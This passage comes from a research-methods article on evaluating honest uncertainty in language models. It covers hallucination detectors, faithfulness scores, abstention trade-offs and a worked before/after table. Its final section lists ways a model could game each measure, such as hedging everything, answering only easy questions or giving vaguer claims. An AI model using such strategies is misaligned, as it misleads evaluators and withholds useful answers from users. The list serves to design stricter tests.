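|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors | 62% → 64% | 36% → 4% | 2% → 32% |
| Average hallucination score | 0.43 → 0.42 | 0.54 → 0.42 | 0.61 → 0.57 |
| Errors the detectors missed | 36% → 36% | 34% → 50% | 23% → 31% |
| Detected errors corrected | 30% → 30% | 4% → 2% | 0% → 0.4% |

The detection methods corrected almost nothing except semantic illusions. They gave their highest hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues count as a failure because an honest "I don't know" is not a hallucination. Their explanation is that the detectors look for signs of doubt, such as hedges or disagreement among repeated answers, and that confabulations contain few of these signs.

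This finding is less damning than it looks, because the labels describe how the model handles a question under all the conditions, whereas the detectors saw only the original prompt. Allowing the model to say "I don't know" raised the share of errors on which it expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. So on about 30 of every 32 questions where the model expressed uncertainty when allowed to, it had shown none in its wrong answer to the original prompt. A user would want the detector to flag those answers.

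The results also leave out how often a method turned expressed uncertainty into a confident error, which is the outcome that matters most here. They do show how often it turned uncertainty into a right answer.

The labelling protocol is still useful for testing an intervention. Researchers ask the model each question in about ten paraphrases that add no hints, with little or no randomness in decoding. Kim and colleagues tried up to 30 paraphrases and found that labels from ten agreed closely with those from the full set, at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They advise researchers to check that the labels also stabilize on their own data.

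Testing a question with ten paraphrases can still mislabel it. On the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly in 17% of the paraphrases and Llama in 13%. A model with a 15% success rate would fail all ten independent attempts about 20% of the time, and the question would look like a confabulation. A lucky guess can also look like knowledge the model could access. A model that guesses with a 10% chance of being right has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

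### Comparing the wording with the internal state

A test of honest hedging has to compare expressed with internal uncertainty. The faithfulness score that Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024 does this by measuring the gap between a claim's decisiveness and the model's confidence in it. In practice, a judge model reads the reply and rates its decisiveness, $d$, from 0 to 1. The model under test then answers the question 20 more times. If the reply makes one claim and $c$ of those answers contradict it, the score is

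$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \left|\,d - \left(1 - \frac{c}{20}\right)\right|$$

Each step can go wrong.

The judge may misread the wording. Yona and colleagues found that their judge's ratings generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret hedges. But *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested the same scoring setup on 300 hedged answers and found a correlation of only 0.21 between its ratings and the human averages. The paper's own prompt and choice of judge raised this to 0.67. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.88 on short texts with a newer judge. Faithfulness scores may therefore differ between papers because the judges differ.

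Readers also disagree about what a hedge means. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents the confidence a sentence conveys as a distribution instead of a single number. Suppose half of readers take a phrase to mean 30% and half take it to mean 90%. The average is 60%, so the phrase appears to suit a model that is 60% sure, although it misleads every reader by 30 points.

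A model might also use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, and software could then translate the word into a confidence level. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets. They measured the average internal confidence behind each hedge on one set of questions, then used that average to predict a model's confidence when it used the same hedge on other questions. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets, so a translation that works on one dataset can fail on another.

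Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as an option. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 without it. This is a reason to trust the difference between a hedged and an unhedged answer more than the difference between "probably" and "perhaps".

### Estimating internal uncertainty

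Repeated answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Long answers are also hard to compare because each one mentions different facts. To deal with this, Liu and colleagues check whether each repeated answer supports a claim, and give half credit to answers that neither support nor contradict it. If a biography includes a year of birth, and four of 20 repeats give the same year while the other 16 don't mention it, confidence is (4 + 8)/20, or 60%. Under the 2024 formula it would be 100%, since no answer contradicts the claim. The choice of formula could therefore change whether the same wording is judged overconfident or faithful.

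A reasoning model's steps also depend on one another. Gani and colleagues kept the text up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and measured how many continuations were consistent with the original step. They compared this estimate with two others, one based on token probabilities and one that also used the model's hidden activations. Across whole reasoning texts, the decisiveness of the wording correlated at 0.63 with the token-based estimate but only 0.10 with the estimate from repeated continuations.

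The choice of estimate can reverse a comparison between models. DeepSeek-R1-8B had a higher average faithfulness score than QwQ-32B by the token-based estimate (0.78 against 0.76), but a lower one by repeated continuations (0.66 against 0.67). The token-based estimate also needs an arbitrary conversion to a scale of 0 to 1. Gani and colleagues divide the raw value by eight and cap the result. Dividing by ten instead would lower every uncapped value by a fifth and change its gap from the wording.

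Counting hedges without estimating internal uncertainty would be worse. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on reasoning written by another model. On hard science questions, the fine-tuned version's reasoning sounded much less certain, with decisiveness falling from 0.80 to 0.46, even though token-based confidence rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. Its faithfulness score dropped from 0.80 to 0.60.

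Tests also need to measure whether a model's wording is faithful to its internal state separately from whether it agrees with the facts, because Liu and colleagues found that calibrating confidence against accuracy can make the wording less faithful.

### Measuring the cost in right answers

In 2026 Yona and colleagues advised researchers to prioritize discrimination over calibration and to plot the full curve of right answers kept against errors remaining. Researchers should claim a real improvement only if a method keeps more right answers than its rival at the same error rate. Otherwise the method may only have made the model more cautious.

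Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) provide figures for this comparison in *Do I Really Know?*. One method, knowledge probing, trains a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong. Their own method, VeriFY, trains it to answer, ask itself a checking question, answer again, and abstain if its two answers conflict. One version of VeriFY trains on this whole sequence, while another leaves out the parts that contain false answers. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on TriviaQA.

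| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained, right before | Other abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.5% | 40.8% | – | 0.7% |
| Knowledge probing | 46.6% | 13.2% | 12.5% | 27.8% |
| VeriFY, all text | 49.3% | 13.2% | 10.1% | 27.4% |
| VeriFY, false answers left out | 54.4% | 17.5% | 6.2% | 21.9% |

The first version of VeriFY improved on knowledge probing because it kept 2.7 more right answers per 100 questions at the same error rate of 13.2%. The second version gave 5.1 more right answers than the first but also 4.3 more wrong ones, so it is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.2 times the reward for a right one.

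Yona and colleagues also recommend checking whether the intervention has made the model worse in other ways. A model trained to abstain on obscure facts may become evasive about well-known ones, or less helpful with reasoning and programming.

### Following 1,000 questions

Totals can hide how a model's replies to individual questions changed. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) therefore cross-tabulated each model's replies before and after training as right, wrong or "I don't know", and derived two scores from the table. Prudence is how often the trained model says "I don't know" to questions it got right neither before nor after training. Over-conservativeness is how often it says "I don't know" to questions it previously got right. Their table has no separate category for hedged wrong answers. Adding one would show which answers stayed wrong but lost their hedge.

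Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. It gets 500 right, gets 300 wrong, and abstains on 200. It hedges 120 of the wrong answers. Each row below shows what happened to the questions that started in that category after intervention A.

| Before A | Right after | Hedged wrong after | Confident wrong after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (500) | 490 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong (120) | 30 | 20 | 70 | 0 |
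| Confident wrong (180) | 60 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Abstained (200) | 20 | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| **Total** | **600** | **20** | **260** | **120** |

Intervention B starts from the same model.

| Before B | Right after | Hedged wrong after | Confident wrong after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (500) | 490 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong (120) | 30 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident wrong (180) | 30 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
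| Abstained (200) | 50 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
| **Total** | **600** | **130** | **150** | **120** |

Both interventions raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, cut errors from 300 to 280 and leave 120 abstentions. Accuracy on attempted questions rises from 62.5% to 68.2% in both cases. If hedged errors count as wrong, the interventions also get the same results on both of Yang and colleagues' scores, with 31% for prudence and zero for over-conservativeness.

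But A raises confident errors from 180 to 260, while B lowers them to 150. A turns 60 abstentions and 70 hedged errors into confident errors, so the trade takes its most harmful form on 130 questions. B does neither, but it replaces 30 abstentions with hedged errors, a milder loss of expressed uncertainty that some readers might not mind.

Penalizing errors distinguishes the two interventions only if the penalty depends on whether the answer was hedged. If every wrong answer loses the same number of points, both interventions score higher than the original model at any penalty. If only confident errors lose points, A scores higher than the original model only when the penalty is less than 1.25 times the points for a right answer. At a penalty of three points per confident error, the original model scores −40, A scores −180 and B scores 150.

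A complete table would also split the right answers into hedged and unhedged. Otherwise, if an intervention made the model hedge all its answers, the table would show that it had eliminated confident errors but not that it had also made the model hedge its right answers.

### Controls for a fair comparison

The prompt has to be the same before and after the intervention, because a single added sentence can change how often a model expresses doubt. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, nearly a third of all errors became expressions of uncertainty when the prompt allowed the model to say "I don't know". Testing the model before and after the intervention, with both an ordinary prompt and one that invites doubt, would show whether it lost the ability to express uncertainty or only became less likely to do so without an invitation.

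If decoding is random, some answers will change even without an intervention. Running the original model twice gives a baseline. If ten of its 120 hedged errors became confident errors on the second run, random decoding would account for about ten of the 70 that did so after A.

The most direct test of wording compares answers whose correctness did not change after the intervention. This excludes hedges that disappeared because the model learned the answer. Among the questions that the model got wrong both before and after A, it originally hedged on 90 and dropped the hedge on 70 of those. For B, there were also 90 such questions, and the model dropped no hedges. Abstentions need to be counted separately. The 2024 faithfulness score leaves out questions that a model declines to answer, so it can change just because the model attempts different questions.

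Scoring the results with several penalties, such as one, three and nine points per confident error, shows which users an intervention would help.

Tests on unfamiliar topics check whether the model learned to recognize its own uncertainty or only which subjects in the training data were difficult. Liu and Cohan's results suggest this matters for hedges as well as stated probabilities.

For long answers, the table should have a row for each fact instead of each question. For a biography, researchers could list 20 facts in advance, such as the person's birthplace and first job, and record whether each version of the model states the fact correctly, hedges an error, asserts an error or leaves the fact out. Without a fixed list, a model could appear more accurate by leaving out the facts it used to hedge. When the grader splits an answer into claims, each hedge has to stay with its claim.

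### How a model could game each measure

Every measure here has a strategy that would give a good score without honest uncertainty.

| Measure | How a model could score well | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of confident errors | Hedge every answer | Share of right answers with a hedge |
| Attempted accuracy | Answer only the easiest questions | Right answers lost |
| Calibration error | State its average accuracy every time | Discrimination |
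| AUROC | State 99% for likely answers and 98% for doubtful ones | Calibration error |
| Faithfulness | Repeat one answer every time, without a hedge | Accuracy of its consistent answers |
| Share of claims that are true | Make vaguer claims | How specific the claims are |

A model can express uncertainty honestly by giving a less specific answer, as Jiang, Liu and Van Durme show in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. For example, if a model is asked for the largest city in the United States and assigns most probability to Los Angeles but some to New York, it could reply "a coastal city". By answering less specifically, a model with 7 billion parameters got a higher factuality score than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions. A reader who needs the name of the city still doesn't have it, so the score is misleading unless researchers also report how specific the answers are.

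A model can also imitate honest hedging by relying on surface features. Yona and colleagues warn that training might teach it to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of its internal state. A model following that rule could score well on a benchmark that mixes famous and obscure subjects, because models tend to be less sure about obscure ones. A stricter test would use only equally obscure subjects and check whether the model hedges more often when its answers to the same question disagree.
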